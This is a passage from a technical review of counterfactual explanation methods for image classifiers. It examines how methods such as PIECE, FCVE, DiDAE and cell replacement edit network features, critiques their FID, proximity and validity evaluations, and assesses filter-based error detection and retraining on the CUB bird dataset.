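The examples far beyond the boundary are easier to interpret. In one, the classifier mistook a checked coat for a shirt, and the checks gradually disappeared as the images moved towards "coat". The checks plausibly caused the mistake, since many shirts in Fashion-MNIST have such patterns.

### Copying regions from another photograph

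Activations copied from a real image are each realistic on their own. Goyal and colleagues' method, introduced earlier, copies cells from one photograph's feature maps into another's. In VGG-16, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells, each holding 512 activations. The method tries every way of replacing one cell of the source image with one cell of the target-class image, 2,401 combinations in all, and keeps the replacement that most increases the target class's probability. It repeats this until the predicted label changes.

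On CUB, the label changed after an average of 7.4 replacements for a randomly chosen target class and 5.3 for a similar species, or about a seventh and a tenth of the cells. The search took less than two seconds per image. The first cell chosen in the source image was the same in 78% of comparisons between different photographs of the target class, but in only 42% of comparisons between different target classes. The method's choices therefore seem to depend more on the contrast between the species than on which photograph supplies the cells.

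One of their examples uses the same two bird species that Tariq and colleagues later used. The network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hardly visible. The search copied a red spot from another photograph.

Other replacements make less sense. The search usually chose cells near a labelled part of the bird, such as the crown or a wing, but the cells corresponded to the same part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case it replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs.

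In a classifier with global average pooling and a linear head, it wouldn't matter which removed cell is paired with which inserted cell. Pooling adds up the cells regardless of position, so g depends only on which cells are removed and which are inserted. Replacing the head with the legs and the wing with the beak gives the same result as replacing the head with the beak and the wing with the legs. The removed and inserted cells could therefore be chosen separately, which for two classes would take 98 evaluations instead of 2,401. The pairing can carry information only if the later layers are sensitive to position, as the dense layers of the original VGG-16 are.

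Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people learn to distinguish birds. They trained 26 graduate students on pairs of species and highlighted the exchanged regions after each mistake. The students then identified 78.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 74.3% after seeing heat maps from Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting important regions, and 71.1% without explanations. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at 51%, so it is unclear whether the counterfactuals helped.

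Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, apply the same idea to misclassified images, with two changes meant to produce more sensible replacements. They first find the cell that contributes most to the wrong prediction by dimming the feature map around each cell in turn and measuring how far the prediction falls. They then replace that cell with one from a set of 20 correctly classified images, preferring a cell that is similar to the original and that increases the probability of the correct class. Preferring similar cells should make it more likely that a head is replaced with a head. They repeat this until the classifier predicts the correct class, and count the image as a failure if it hasn't done so after 100 rounds.

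Zhang and colleagues call a cell's contribution an approximate Shapley value, but they remove each cell only once instead of averaging over many subsets. Their measure is therefore a but-for test applied to regions, and it underestimates duplicate evidence, as the same test does on filters.

Their tests evaluate the heat maps derived from the edits. In one test, they start from a blurred photograph and restore pixels in order of their rank in the map. If the map is good, the class's probability should rise early. On CUB with ResNet-50, their average score was 43.0, compared with 41.3 for the best alternative. With VGG-16, they scored 34.3 and the same alternative scored 39.3. They don't report how often the replacements led to the correct label within 100 rounds, which is what readers would most want to know about a counterfactual method.

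### Editing along concepts

A filter doesn't always correspond to one thing a person would recognise. Many researchers think networks represent a concept such as "sky" or "boat" as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of filters. If so, an explanation could raise or lower the activation of a concept instead of a filter.

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) argue that every concept needs two directions. The decoding direction measures how much of the concept is present, and the encoding direction describes how the activations change when there is more of it. The two directions differ when something else affects the same filters.

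Suppose one unit of light adds 1 to the activations of two filters, and one unit of red adds 1 to the first filter only. Subtracting the second activation from the first measures red, because the light cancels out. Adding a unit of red, however, means raising the first activation by 1 and leaving the second unchanged. Editing along the decoding direction instead, which raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1, adds two units of red and removes one unit of light.

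One can estimate a concept's encoding direction as cov(x, z) / var(z), where x is the vector of activations and z is the measured amount of the concept. This indicates how much each activation tends to rise when z rises by one unit. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn both directions together from unlabelled images, then use annotated images to name the concepts. Their method recovered the known directions in synthetic tests. They present counterfactual explanations as one use of the pairs, and demonstrate correcting a faulty model in a toy setting.

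Their argument also applies to Mirror-CFE. The weight differences D(k) are a decoding direction, since the head uses them to measure how much more an image resembles one class than the other. Reflecting g along D can therefore change features unrelated to the difference between the birds, such as the lighting. This is less of a problem for PIECE because its new values come from images of the target class.

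*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a related problem with a classifier trained to recognise blond hair on photographs in which nearly all blond people were women. A method that moved straight across the decision boundary changed hair colour, make-up and gender at once. The paper's own method, DiDAE, changes one concept at a time, and for this dataset it used directions fitted to labelled attributes. DiDAE produces about 14 counterfactuals per second, compared with about 0.02 for SCE, the strongest gradient-based method tested. But on the paper's main measure of successful label changes, SCE reached 96.5% and DiDAE 58.9%.

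### Finding the concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Labelled attributes aren't always available, so Bender and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called atoms. The dictionary can hold more atoms than the vector has dimensions. An edit changes the coefficient c of one atom v to a new value c′:

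z′ = z + (c′ − c) v

DiDAE sets c′ to the largest or smallest value found in a set of real images, whichever moves the classifier towards the other label. This keeps the coefficient realistic, but not necessarily the whole edited vector.

To find the atoms that matter to a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the atoms and gives most of them a weight of zero. For the remaining atoms, it checks whether editing an atom's coefficient would change the linear model's prediction, which Bender and colleagues call a latent flip. It then turns the edited vector into an image and runs the real classifier on it. A flip counts as verified only if the classifier's label changes and the coefficient, measured again from the new image, has moved in the intended direction.

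This procedure also works for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines them using attention instead of sliding filters over the image. Bender and colleagues trained linear heads on top of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, and used a published dictionary of 6,144 atoms for CLIP, a different network trained on images and captions. The edits therefore change CLIP's activations, and DINOv3 receives only the finished image. A verified flip shows that the classifier responds to the visible change, but it doesn't identify any feature inside the classifier.

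One test used a classifier trained to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats on photographs selected to make a jet of water a misleading clue. The water-jet atom ranked first, with 444 latent flips, of which 92 passed verification. Another atom, automatically labelled "hertfordshire", had 309 latent flips but only 4 verified ones. In a synthetic test with about 1,000 atoms, only the two atoms for the real clue and the planted false clue had any verified flips.

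Most latent flips thus failed when checked on an image. Some of these failures may come from the linear model and some from the decoder, so the figures don't apply directly to methods that edit a classifier's own features. They are still a reason for caution about the MI explainer, because Tariq and colleagues test its edits only by running the head on the edited vector.

The same ranking for an unaltered pair of ImageNet classes, freight cars and passenger cars, suggested that the classifier used rail tracks as a shortcut. The 40 verified flips showed that a view straight down the rails could be enough for the classifier to predict "freight car", even with no car in the picture. The evidence is less clear than in the planted case because many of these edits redrew the whole scene instead of adding tracks, and because the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars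 wrong among the real test photographs with tracks.

### How the methods differ

| Method | What it edits | Rule | Can activations fall? | What one has to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIECE | Individual features | Replace values that are improbable for the target class with its expected values | Yes | A GAN, plus fitted statistics for each class |
| Mirror-CFE | All features whose weights differ between the classes | Reflect g across the boundary | Yes, even below zero | A decoder from features to images |
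| Cell replacement (Goyal and colleagues) | Cells of the last feature maps | Copy the cell that most increases the target class's probability | Yes | Nothing |
| Cell replacement (Zhang and colleagues) | Cells of the last feature maps | Replace the cell that contributes most to the error with a similar, helpful one | Yes | Nothing |
| Direction pairs (Doumanoglou and colleagues) | A concept direction | Move along the encoding direction | Yes | The pairs of directions |
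| DiDAE | One concept direction in a separate network, or two at once | Move to the limit of the values found in real images | Yes | A dictionary and a decoder, unless published ones fit, plus a linear model of the classifier |

All six can lower activations, so in principle they can also produce the explanation "without the red patch", which the MI explainer cannot. PIECE and Mirror-CFE use the networks they train only to draw the result as an image. Both compute their edit of g from the head's weights, with PIECE also using class statistics, and the new label can be checked without drawing an image. DiDAE needs its decoder because an edit to CLIP's activations affects the classifier only through the decoded image.

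## From edited activations to something a person can see

A list of changed activations means little to someone looking at a photograph of a bird. PIECE and Mirror-CFE therefore generate an image, but the CFE model outputs only filter numbers and amounts. Tariq and colleagues make the filter numbers readable by naming each filter after the images that activate it. FCVE, the model's visual extension, adds a decoder that turns the edited activations into an image.

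### How a filter number gets a name

For each photograph, Tariq and colleagues rank the MC or MI filters by activation and examine the top three. They enlarge each filter's feature map to the size of a photograph and lay it over the bird, so that the highlighted area shows where the filter responds. For MI filters they use photographs of the target class, because the original photograph may not contain the pattern. They name each filter after what they see in the highlighted area, such as the red eye for filter 15 and the bluish tinge on the wing for filter 158.

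They call the enlarged map the filter's receptive field. The term usually refers to a much larger area, the part of the image that can influence one value in the map. For an image 224 pixels wide, each feature map in VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 values. Each value covers a square 16 pixels wide when enlarged, but pixels anywhere in a square 196 pixels wide can influence it, and those near the centre usually count most. So a highlight over a cowbird's eye can't show whether the filter responds to the red iris, the dark feathers around it or the shape of the head.

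Settling the question would require images that separate the red eye from the dark feathers and the head, such as a pale bird with a red eye or a cowbird with its eye painted black. More photographs of the same species don't settle it, because these features nearly always appear together.

The ranking can also be misleading, because a filter that was already active in the original photograph can have a high total activation even if the explainer barely raised it. This may be why the top three MI filters include filter 297, the black-neck filter, which Tariq and colleagues say "is not activated with higher magnitude". Ranking the filters by the amount added, multiplied by how much each added unit helps the target class, would show which changes matter most to the new label.

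### Filters with more than one meaning

Many filters respond to several unrelated patterns, a property called polysemanticity. One reason is that a layer must represent many patterns with a limited number of filters. The bird classifier also started from weights learned on ImageNet, where most classes aren't birds, so some of its filters may still respond to patterns that don't involve birds.

The images that activate a filter most strongly may not show everything it responds to. Suppose the red-eye filter has an activation of 3 on each of 20 photographs of cowbirds and 1 on each of 300 photographs with red berries. The top 20 images all show cowbirds, so anyone naming the filter from them would call it "red eye". Yet the berries account for 300 of its 360 units of activation. If a photograph gives the filter an activation of 1, berries are a much more likely cause than an eye. Someone who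 looked only at photographs of cowbirds would miss the berries completely.

Tariq and colleagues' descriptions suggest that some filters have several meanings. They describe filter 158 as responding to the bluish wing when they explain why a blackbird isn't a cowbird, but as highlighting the eye when they explain a photograph of a cowbird. They use filter 147 and two others to show the importance of the blackbird's red wing spot, but filter 147 also highlights the cowbird's head and beak. The differing descriptions of a filter may have a common cause, such as a glossy texture on both the wing and the head, or one of them may be a mistake. The descriptions come from a few hand-picked images, so they can't show how common such filters are in this network.

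If filter 158 does respond to both eyes and wings, the instruction to raise it is ambiguous, because either a bluer wing or a different eye might raise it. The number still correctly describes the edit to g, but we can no longer conclude from it that "it would have been a cowbird with a bluer wing". Looking at images from every class and across the filter's full range of activations, rather than only the highest, could make the names given to filters more reliable. Even this would miss the inhibiting features that Hesse and colleagues describe.

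Another option is to edit concepts that are spread over many filters. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested this on a photograph that a ResNet18 network correctly labels "driveway" with 69% confidence. Their concept detectors divide the photograph into labelled regions, so a person can see where the network detects a road or a building. When they replaced the activations for the road with those for a building, the label changed to "apartment building", with only 22% confidence. Replacing the building with an aeroplane instead gave "runway" at 57%. In both cases, removing the original concept without adding a new one left the label unchanged. The new labels therefore depended on the inserted concept, so "removing the road" would be an incomplete description of the edit. A person can see which named concept was edited and where, but the accuracy of the names depends on how well the detectors match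 what people mean by "road" or "building".

### Painting the features into the photograph

One can test whether a filter's name is accurate by changing the photograph. Tariq and colleagues painted the two cowbird features onto the photograph of the red-winged blackbird and ran the classifier again.

| Change to the photograph | Result |
|---|---|
| Eye colour changed to match a cowbird's | Label still not "Bronzed cowbird" |
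| Bluish patch added to the wing | "Bronzed cowbird", 53% |
| Both changes | "Bronzed cowbird", 82% |

This is a stronger test than editing g, because the changed pixels pass through the whole classifier. It shows that these changes, as painted, were enough to alter the label of this photograph. Tariq and colleagues conclude from this result that the MI filters are important.

In this photograph, the wing patch raised cowbird's odds far more than the eye did. Before the painting, cowbird was in third place behind a class with 99.9%, so its odds were less than 1 to 1,000. Painting the wing patch raised them more than a thousandfold, to about 1.1 to 1. Adding the eye then raised them about fourfold, to 4.6 to 1. If the eye had the same effect without the wing patch, painting it alone would leave cowbird below 0.5%, which is consistent with the unchanged label.

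However, the blue wing patch may have changed the label by removing evidence for "blackbird", as in the toy classifier without its red patch, rather than by adding blue. The blackbird's most distinctive feature is the red spot on its wing, and the paint may have covered or dulled part of it. A grey patch of the same size in the same place would have been a useful control, as would a blue patch elsewhere on the bird.

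The test also doesn't show that filters 15 and 158 caused the change. Tariq and colleagues don't report these filters' activations before and after the painting, so other filters may have caused it. To find out, one could run the painted photograph through the classifier with the two filters reset to their original activations and see whether the label returns to "blackbird". If it stays "cowbird", the painted features affect the label, but the filters named after them aren't needed for that effect.

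A single photograph can't establish a general claim. The people who painted the features also knew which result they wanted, and a slightly different shade or position might have given another probability. It would be more convincing to paint the same features onto many blackbirds, with colours and positions fixed in advance, and compare the results with those of control patches.

### How FCVE draws an edit

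Khan and colleagues, who published FCVE in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in March 2024, use a trained decoder instead of hand painting. The decoder has fewer layers than the classifier and uses deconvolution and upsampling layers to enlarge small feature maps step by step.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The classifier's convolutional layers, which stay frozen, convert each training image x into features C(x).
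2. The decoder D learns to rebuild the image from these unedited features. Training minimises the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between x and D(C(x)).
3. For a new image, the CFE model predicts the MC filters to keep and the MI filters to raise.
4. The decoder receives the edited features and draws the counterfactual, x′.

Khan and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two kinds of edit. Their algorithm tests the MC mask and the MI additions separately, but the equation for the final image includes both. Presumably, a counterfactual picture comes from g + F, where F contains the MI additions.

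All the published pictures come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one set of examples, six sevens written in different styles, three with a bar through the stem, become nines. In another, T-shirts become long-sleeved pullovers. Trousers also become shirts, which is a much larger change.

It is unclear how well the method would work on photographs of birds. The images in these datasets are only 28 by 28 pixels, and VGG-16 halves the width and height four times before its last group of convolutional layers. If Khan and colleagues used the images at their original size, each feature map in the last layer would have one value, and averaging it would change nothing. For a bird photograph, each map has many values, but the CFE model gives only one amount per filter, so the decoder would need some rule for where to draw the red eye.

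### What FID and proximity measure

Khan and colleagues evaluate their pictures by two numbers, and lower is better for both. Proximity is the average absolute difference per pixel between the original image and the counterfactual:

proximity = (1/N) Σ_i ‖x_i − x′_i‖₁ / (C H W)

N is the number of images, and C, H and W are the number of colour channels, the height and the width. Moving a digit slightly to one side can produce a large value, although the two images look almost the same to a person. A small change that no one notices produces a low value even if it flips the label.

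The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. One passes both sets through a trained network and calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features for each set. The distance is

FID = |μ − μ′|² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ is the standard deviation. If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated images have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The measure ignores which counterfactual belongs to which original, and it doesn't involve the label that the explained classifier gives to any of them.

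The table combines Khan and colleagues' results with those from *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations* (Khorram and Li, 2022), which introduced C3LT. ExplainGAN, another of the methods, generates new content for a masked region of the image. The last column gives validity, the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigned to the target class. Each cell gives the MNIST result, then the Fashion-MNIST result.

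| Images | FID | Proximity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCVE | 0.50 / 2.02 | 0.098 / 0.198 | Not reported |
| C3LT | 22.83 / 62.31 | 0.072 / 0.116 | 99.9% / 100% |
| ExplainGAN | 41.12 / 76.52 | 0.074 / 0.135 | 99.7% / 99.8% |
| Cell replacement (Goyal and colleagues) | 47.53 / 83.77 | 0.055 / 0.054 | 23.1% / 14.5% |
| Pertinent negatives (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | 50.03 / 96.87 | 0.016 / 0.013 | 46.9% / 62.0% |
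| Adversarial attack | 203.07 / 140.28 | 0.229 / 0.196 | 99.8% / 100% |
| Real images of the target class | 8.37 / 16.26 | | |

Khan and colleagues emphasise FCVE's low FID as evidence that its pictures closely resemble real data. Its FID is far lower than its rivals', but the comparison is almost certainly invalid. All 16 numbers they print for the four rival methods are identical to those in Khorram and Li, so they seem to have copied them rather than run the methods again. In Khorram and Li's tests, real images of the target class scored 8.37 and 16.26. (Real images don't score zero, because two finite samples never match exactly.) FCVE's scores are much lower, so if the comparison were valid, its pictures would have to be much more realistic than real images. More likely, Khan and colleagues calculated FID differently.

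Small choices in how FID is calculated can change the score a great deal. In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) take their MNIST features from the digit classifier because, they point out, networks trained on ImageNet are poorly suited to handwritten digits. Their method, which gradually transforms an image into one of the target class, has an FID of 105.7 on MNIST, although 99.6% of its images receive the target label. That score can't be compared with FCVE's 0.50 because the two are on different scales. Sevellec and colleagues recommend comparing methods only under the same evaluation procedure.

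The choice of real images also affects what FID measures. Sevellec and colleagues calculate one FID against the target class, to measure realism, and another against the source class, to measure how far the images have moved. Khan and colleagues define FID as a comparison of real and generated images, but they also describe it as a subtraction between the query images and their counterfactuals. If they used the query images, their FID would measure closeness to the source class, and a decoder that ignored the edit and copied its input would get an excellent score.

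FCVE aims to make only minimal changes, but its changes are large, and its proximity is the worst of the five counterfactual methods on both datasets. MNIST images are mostly black, with an average brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, so erasing the digit completely would give a proximity of about 0.13. FCVE's changes average 0.098. For Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding figures are about 0.29 and 0.198.

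But a low proximity score isn't necessarily a success either. The two methods with the lowest scores often failed to change the label, and a method that returned every image untouched would get the best possible score, zero. The adversarial attack has nearly perfect validity but produces very unrealistic images, so Khorram and Li warn against relying on validity alone. Without a validity figure for FCVE, it's unclear what its large pixel changes achieved.

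### Whether the picture shows the classifier's reasons

Khan and colleagues claim that FCVE's pictures are faithful because they come from edits to the classifier's own features. This gives FCVE an advantage over methods with a separate encoder. *Looking in the mirror* notes, for example, that C3LT's external encoder may introduce a bias that doesn't match the classifier. FCVE's decoder receives only the classifier's features, so its pictures can't show a difference between two source images if that difference is missing from the features. If the decoder stays the same, any difference between its pictures with and without the edit must come from the edit.

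However, the decoder's training determines what that difference looks like. Suppose birds with red eyes always have glossy wings in the training photographs. The decoder may then draw glossy wings whenever the red-eye activation is high, even if gloss has no effect on the classifier. A person looking at the picture would naturally conclude that the classifier relies on glossy wings.

The training loss encourages this kind of guessing. When the features leave a pixel uncertain, the guess with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of its possible values. If a pixel is white in 60% of the training images with nearly the same features and black in the other 40%, the best decoder always paints it white. The white pixel looks like a definite part of the counterfactual, although it only reflects what is most common in the training images.

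For the same reason, Khan and colleagues need a control for their conclusion that shape matters more than pattern in distinguishing T-shirts from pullovers. They base it on pictures of pullovers that keep the overall shape of the original T-shirts but lose some of the patterns. The decoder might lose those patterns even when it rebuilds an unedited T-shirt. To check this, one would have to compare D(g + F) with D(g), the reconstruction without the edit, instead of with the original photograph. This comparison would also show how much of FCVE's poor proximity comes from the decoder's reconstruction errors.

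A more basic problem is that the decoder was trained only on combinations of activations that real images produce, while the CFE model's edits may create combinations that no real image produces. Nothing in the training determines what the decoder should draw for these. It may draw a strange image, or a familiar one that hides how strange the edit was.

The toy classifier shows how the familiar image could mislead. Suppose an edit raises the red eye from 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves the red patch at 3. Cowbird then scores 9.5 and blackbird 8. If the decoder's training images never showed both features on one bird, it may draw an ordinary cowbird with a red eye and no red patch. The classifier would label that picture "cowbird" with high confidence, but a viewer could conclude from it that the red patch had to be removed, even though the edit didn't change the patch.

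Something similar may have happened with the digits. Khan and colleagues describe one counterfactual as removing part of a 6 to make it a 0, but the MI explainer can only add activation. It may have raised the activation of a filter that responds to the absence of a stroke, or the decoder may simply have drawn a typical 0. The picture fits both explanations, so it can't show which filters changed or what they detect.

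*CounterFlow* gives another reason not to assume that every visible change helped produce the new label. Sevellec and colleagues recorded the classifier's prediction at each stage as an image turned into its counterfactual. In most of their examples, the label changed early, so most of the transformation wasn't needed to change it and only made the image look more like a typical member of the new class. The same could be true of FCVE's polished nines and pullovers, especially if the CFE model raises the filters by more than the new label requires.

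Three checks would help separate the edit's effect from the decoder's. The simplest is to run each generated picture through the classifier and report how often it gets the target label. Khan and colleagues don't report this rate, and the label the head gives to g + F is no substitute. Most of the label changes that Bender and colleagues predicted from edited activations failed a similar check.

One should also compare the picture's activations with the edited ones. In the toy example, the picture would pass the label test but fail this comparison, because the activation for the red patch had fallen from 3 to nearly 0. Khan and colleagues cite the earlier class-recall test of the CFE model as evidence of faithfulness, but that test concerns the lists of filters, so it can't detect a decoder that draws the wrong thing.

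Finally, one can test which of the visible changes affect the classifier. Khorram and Li rank the pixels by how much they changed, then copy them in batches from the counterfactual into the original, largest changes first. After each batch, they record the probabilities of the source and target classes. Their score, COUT, is the average probability of the target class minus that of the source class, so it ranges from −1 to 1. On MNIST, C3LT scored 0.948, the adversarial attack 0.471 and Goyal and colleagues' method −0.557. If FCVE's decoder added large changes that didn't affect the classifier, the target class's probability would rise late and the score would be low. A low score wouldn't prove that the decoder was at fault, because the half-copied images may be unlike those the classifier was trained on. A high score would show that the most visible changes in FCVE's pictures are also the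 ones that affect the classifier's output.

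## Finding and repairing a classifier's mistakes

Someone repairing a classifier can work directly with filter numbers, without a decoder's picture. Tariq and colleagues suggest using MC and MI filters to find faulty filters, which a developer could then switch off permanently or retrain. They analyse one misclassified photograph in detail. Tariq and Zia later used the MC filters to build an error detector and a retraining procedure.

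### A blackbird among branches

The classifier labelled the red-winged blackbird mentioned earlier "Myrtle warbler" with 92% probability. The most active MC filter for this image, number 504, responds to the branches behind the bird. It also responds mainly to branches in the three Myrtle warbler photographs that activate it most, so Tariq and colleagues call the filter unreliable and the prediction untrustworthy.

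Raising the activations of the 13 MI filters for the true class, "Red-winged blackbird", gave that class a probability of 91%. Two of these filters, 44 and 131, respond to the red spot on the wing, but this bird's spot is orange. When Tariq and colleagues made it red in the photograph, the classifier returned the correct label with a probability of 96%.

The paper attributes the mistake to both the branches and the orange spot, but the painted photograph is evidence only for the spot, because the classifier recognised the bird with the branches still in the picture. To test the branches, one would replace the background and leave the spot orange.

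Setting filter 504 to zero would be an even easier test. The blackbird's probability was at most 8%, so the warbler led it by at least 2.4 points. Switching the filter off would put the blackbird ahead only if the filter contributed more than 2.4 points to that lead. Tariq and colleagues report neither test. The results would affect the choice of repair, because a classifier that fails on orange spots may need more training photographs of birds with orange spots, and switching off filter 504 might not help.

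### Detecting errors without the true label

Tariq and colleagues could choose the right target class because they knew what the bird was. A detector has to work without that knowledge. Tariq and Zia compare the filters behind a new prediction with those that are normal for the predicted class, much as *CausAdv* compares an image with a prototype. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each training image that the classifier labels correctly with a probability above 90%, the explainer predicts the MC filters. Tariq and Zia combine these into one set per class.
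2. For a new image, the explainer predicts the MC filters for the class that the classifier chose.
3. If these filters agree too little with the class's set, the detector flags the prediction as a possible mistake.

They tested the detector on the same VGG-16 bird classifier, which made 1,769 errors on the CUB test images. They measured how well an image's mask agreed with the class's set of filters, using either recall, presumably the share of the set that appears in the mask, or F1, which also accounts for mask filters missing from the set. Two of the three versions of the detector flagged images that scored below the training average, but skipped predictions with a probability above 90% and ignored filters that rarely appeared for the class.

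| Rule | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Share of all errors found | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall below average, confident predictions skipped | 541 | 256 | 31% | 68% |
| F1 below average, confident predictions skipped | 680 | 370 | 38% | 65% |
| Recall below 0.3, nothing skipped | 653 | 369 | 37% | 64% |

About 31% of all predictions were wrong, so a flagged prediction was roughly twice as likely as an average one to be a mistake. The third rule gives the clearest evidence that filter agreement is informative, because the other two also use the classifier's confidence. A comparison with confidence alone is missing. One could flag the 1,022 least confident predictions, as many as the third rule flags, and count the errors among them. If this found as many errors as the third rule, the filters would add nothing beyond what confidence already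 provides.

All three rules missed more than 60% of the errors. Tariq and Zia attribute this to overfitting, since the filters in confident test predictions often don't match the sets from the training images. The explainer may also be a cause, because it can produce a typical mask for its class from nearly any image, including a wrongly labelled one.

The blackbird among the branches shows two further weaknesses. Its 92% probability is above the limit for skipping, so the first two rules would have skipped it. And if filter 504 is an MC filter for many of the training photographs of Myrtle warblers, it belongs to that class's set, and finding it here would make the prediction look more reliable. The detector compares an image with what is usual for the class, so it can't detect a background shortcut that the classifier also uses on the training photographs.

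### The retraining losses

For the repair, Tariq and Zia retrain the classifier on all the training images with two extra losses, one to encourage the filters in the class's set and one to discourage all others. Let MC_c(k) be 1 if filter k is in the set for class c and 0 otherwise, and let f(k) indicate whether the filter is active. Leaving out the norm bars, the printed formulas are

L_MC = −Σ_k MC_c(k) f(k)

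L_nonMC = Σ_k [1 − MC_c(k)] f(k)

L_d = L_CE − λ₁ L_MC + λ₂ L_nonMC

where L_CE is the cross-entropy loss. The two minus signs in front of the first sum cancel, as they do in the CFE model's printed loss, so the total contains +λ₁ Σ_k MC_c(k) f(k), and training would discourage the class's own filters too. With the weights that gave the best result, λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.00005, it would penalise them 20 times as heavily as the others.

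For the CFE model, the reported loss values suggest that the program was correct, but Tariq and Zia give no such values for the retraining. With λ₂ fixed at 0.00002, raising λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.002 steadily lowered training accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%. Either a penalty on useful filters or a reward strong enough to compete with the cross-entropy loss could cause this drop, so the results don't show whether the retraining encouraged or suppressed the filters identified as important in the explanations.

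The formula for f(k) also fails to exclude any filters. Tariq and Zia apply a sigmoid to the pooled activation g(k) and set the result to zero if it is below 0.5. This threshold works in the explainer, where the weighted sums can be negative, but pooled activations are never negative and the sigmoid of zero is exactly 0.5, so every filter passes. For the toy classifier's blackbird photograph, f would be 0.95 for the red patch, 0.88 for the dark body, 0.62 for the red eye, 0.73 for the branches, and 0.5 for a completely inactive filter.

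The losses can still affect training because f rises with the activation, most steeply near zero. They push weak responses up or down instead of counting active filters. If the program rounded f to 0 or 1, as the term "binary filter map" suggests, every value would be 1, so both losses would be constant and the procedure would reduce to ordinary fine-tuning. The detection results don't depend on this formula because they use the explainer's masks.

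### A gain of 1 to 2 per cent

Tariq and Zia describe their main result differently in different parts of the paper. In the abstract, they report a 1–2% improvement on "publicly available datasets", and in the introduction, they say that the false-positive rate improved by 1–2%. But their experiments cover only one dataset, CUB, and one network, and the measure that improved is accuracy on the test images.

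| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 69.48% |
| Retrained without the extra losses | 99.0% | 70.2% |
| Retrained with the extra losses, best of eight settings | 98.7% | 70.64% |

The gain over the original is 1.16 percentage points, and no setting gains close to 2. Tariq and Zia report no false-positive rates, but with 200 classes the average rate per class would be only about 0.15%, so it couldn't have fallen by one or two points.

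Ordinary retraining accounts for 0.72 of the 1.16 points, which leaves 0.44 points, or about 25 photographs, for the extra losses. This probably overstates their effect, because the eight settings averaged 70.39%, one did worse than ordinary retraining, and Tariq and Zia mention no separate validation images for choosing among them. If one retrained classifier is right and another wrong on 5% of the test images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 points, so a gap of 0.44 could easily be chance.

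Recall changed much more for some classes, rising from 30% to 70% for the boat-tailed grackle and falling from 50% to 30% for the American crow. With about 30 test photographs per class, these changes amount to roughly 12 and 6 photographs. Tariq and Zia suggest that recall fell where the original classifier had reached the right label through a bias that the retraining removed. That is possible, but without independent evidence of the bias, this explanation lets both gains and losses count in the method's favour. They also don't show how much each class's recall changed under ordinary retraining.

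### Linking classes to filters by gradients

In *Model Doctor*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2021) proposed a similar repair that doesn't need a trained explainer. For each class, they take about 100 training images that the classifier labels confidently and calculate how strongly the class's score responds to small changes in each feature map. They add up the absolute values of these gradients, averaging over slightly noisy copies of the feature maps, and treat filters with large totals as linked to the class.

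Retraining then adds two penalties. The channel-wise penalty reduces the class score's sensitivity to filters that aren't linked to the class, and the runner-up class score's sensitivity to all filters. The space-wise penalty reduces sensitivity to the background, using rough object outlines that people drew on 20 images per class.

In a network such as ResNet-50, the last feature maps go through only average pooling and a linear layer. The total for filter k and class c is therefore |W(k,c)| for every image. Because the diagnosis would use the absolute values of the linear layer's weights, it would treat a filter with a large negative weight for a class as strongly linked to that class. At this layer, the channel-wise penalty would be an L1 penalty on the small weights of one class and all the weights of another. L1 penalties are a standard way to reduce overfitting, so accuracy could improve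 even if the links explained nothing.

Feng and colleagues tested 16 networks on seven datasets, averaging three runs, and claim gains of 1% to 5%, but the results on several datasets fell outside that range. Using both penalties raised accuracy on ten-class mini-ImageNet tasks by 2.2 to 5.9 points, with the largest gain for VGG-16, which started at 83.0%. On STL-10, every gain was below 1 point. On MNIST, where accuracy was already above 99%, the channel-wise penalty added at most 0.2 points. The space-wise penalty almost always reduced accuracy on the datasets with small images, including by 7.9 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

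They say the classifiers had already reached their best performance under ordinary training, but they don't report a comparison with further ordinary training, which provided most of the gain on CUB, or a run with randomly chosen filters. One of their tests suggests that the position of the space-wise penalty matters. The penalty raised VGG-16's accuracy by 5.6 points with a margin of 30 pixels around the object, but lowered it by 7.5 points with no margin. This supports the outlines people drew, but not the links between filters and classes.

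### Whether better accuracy supports the explanation

Even if retraining with the MC sets improves accuracy, that would not show that the sets contain the right filters. The bird classifier overfits badly, so almost any restriction on training might help.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found this kind of effect in systems that answer questions about images. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train such systems to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random ones. The table gives accuracy on a test set whose common answers differ from those in training.

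| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
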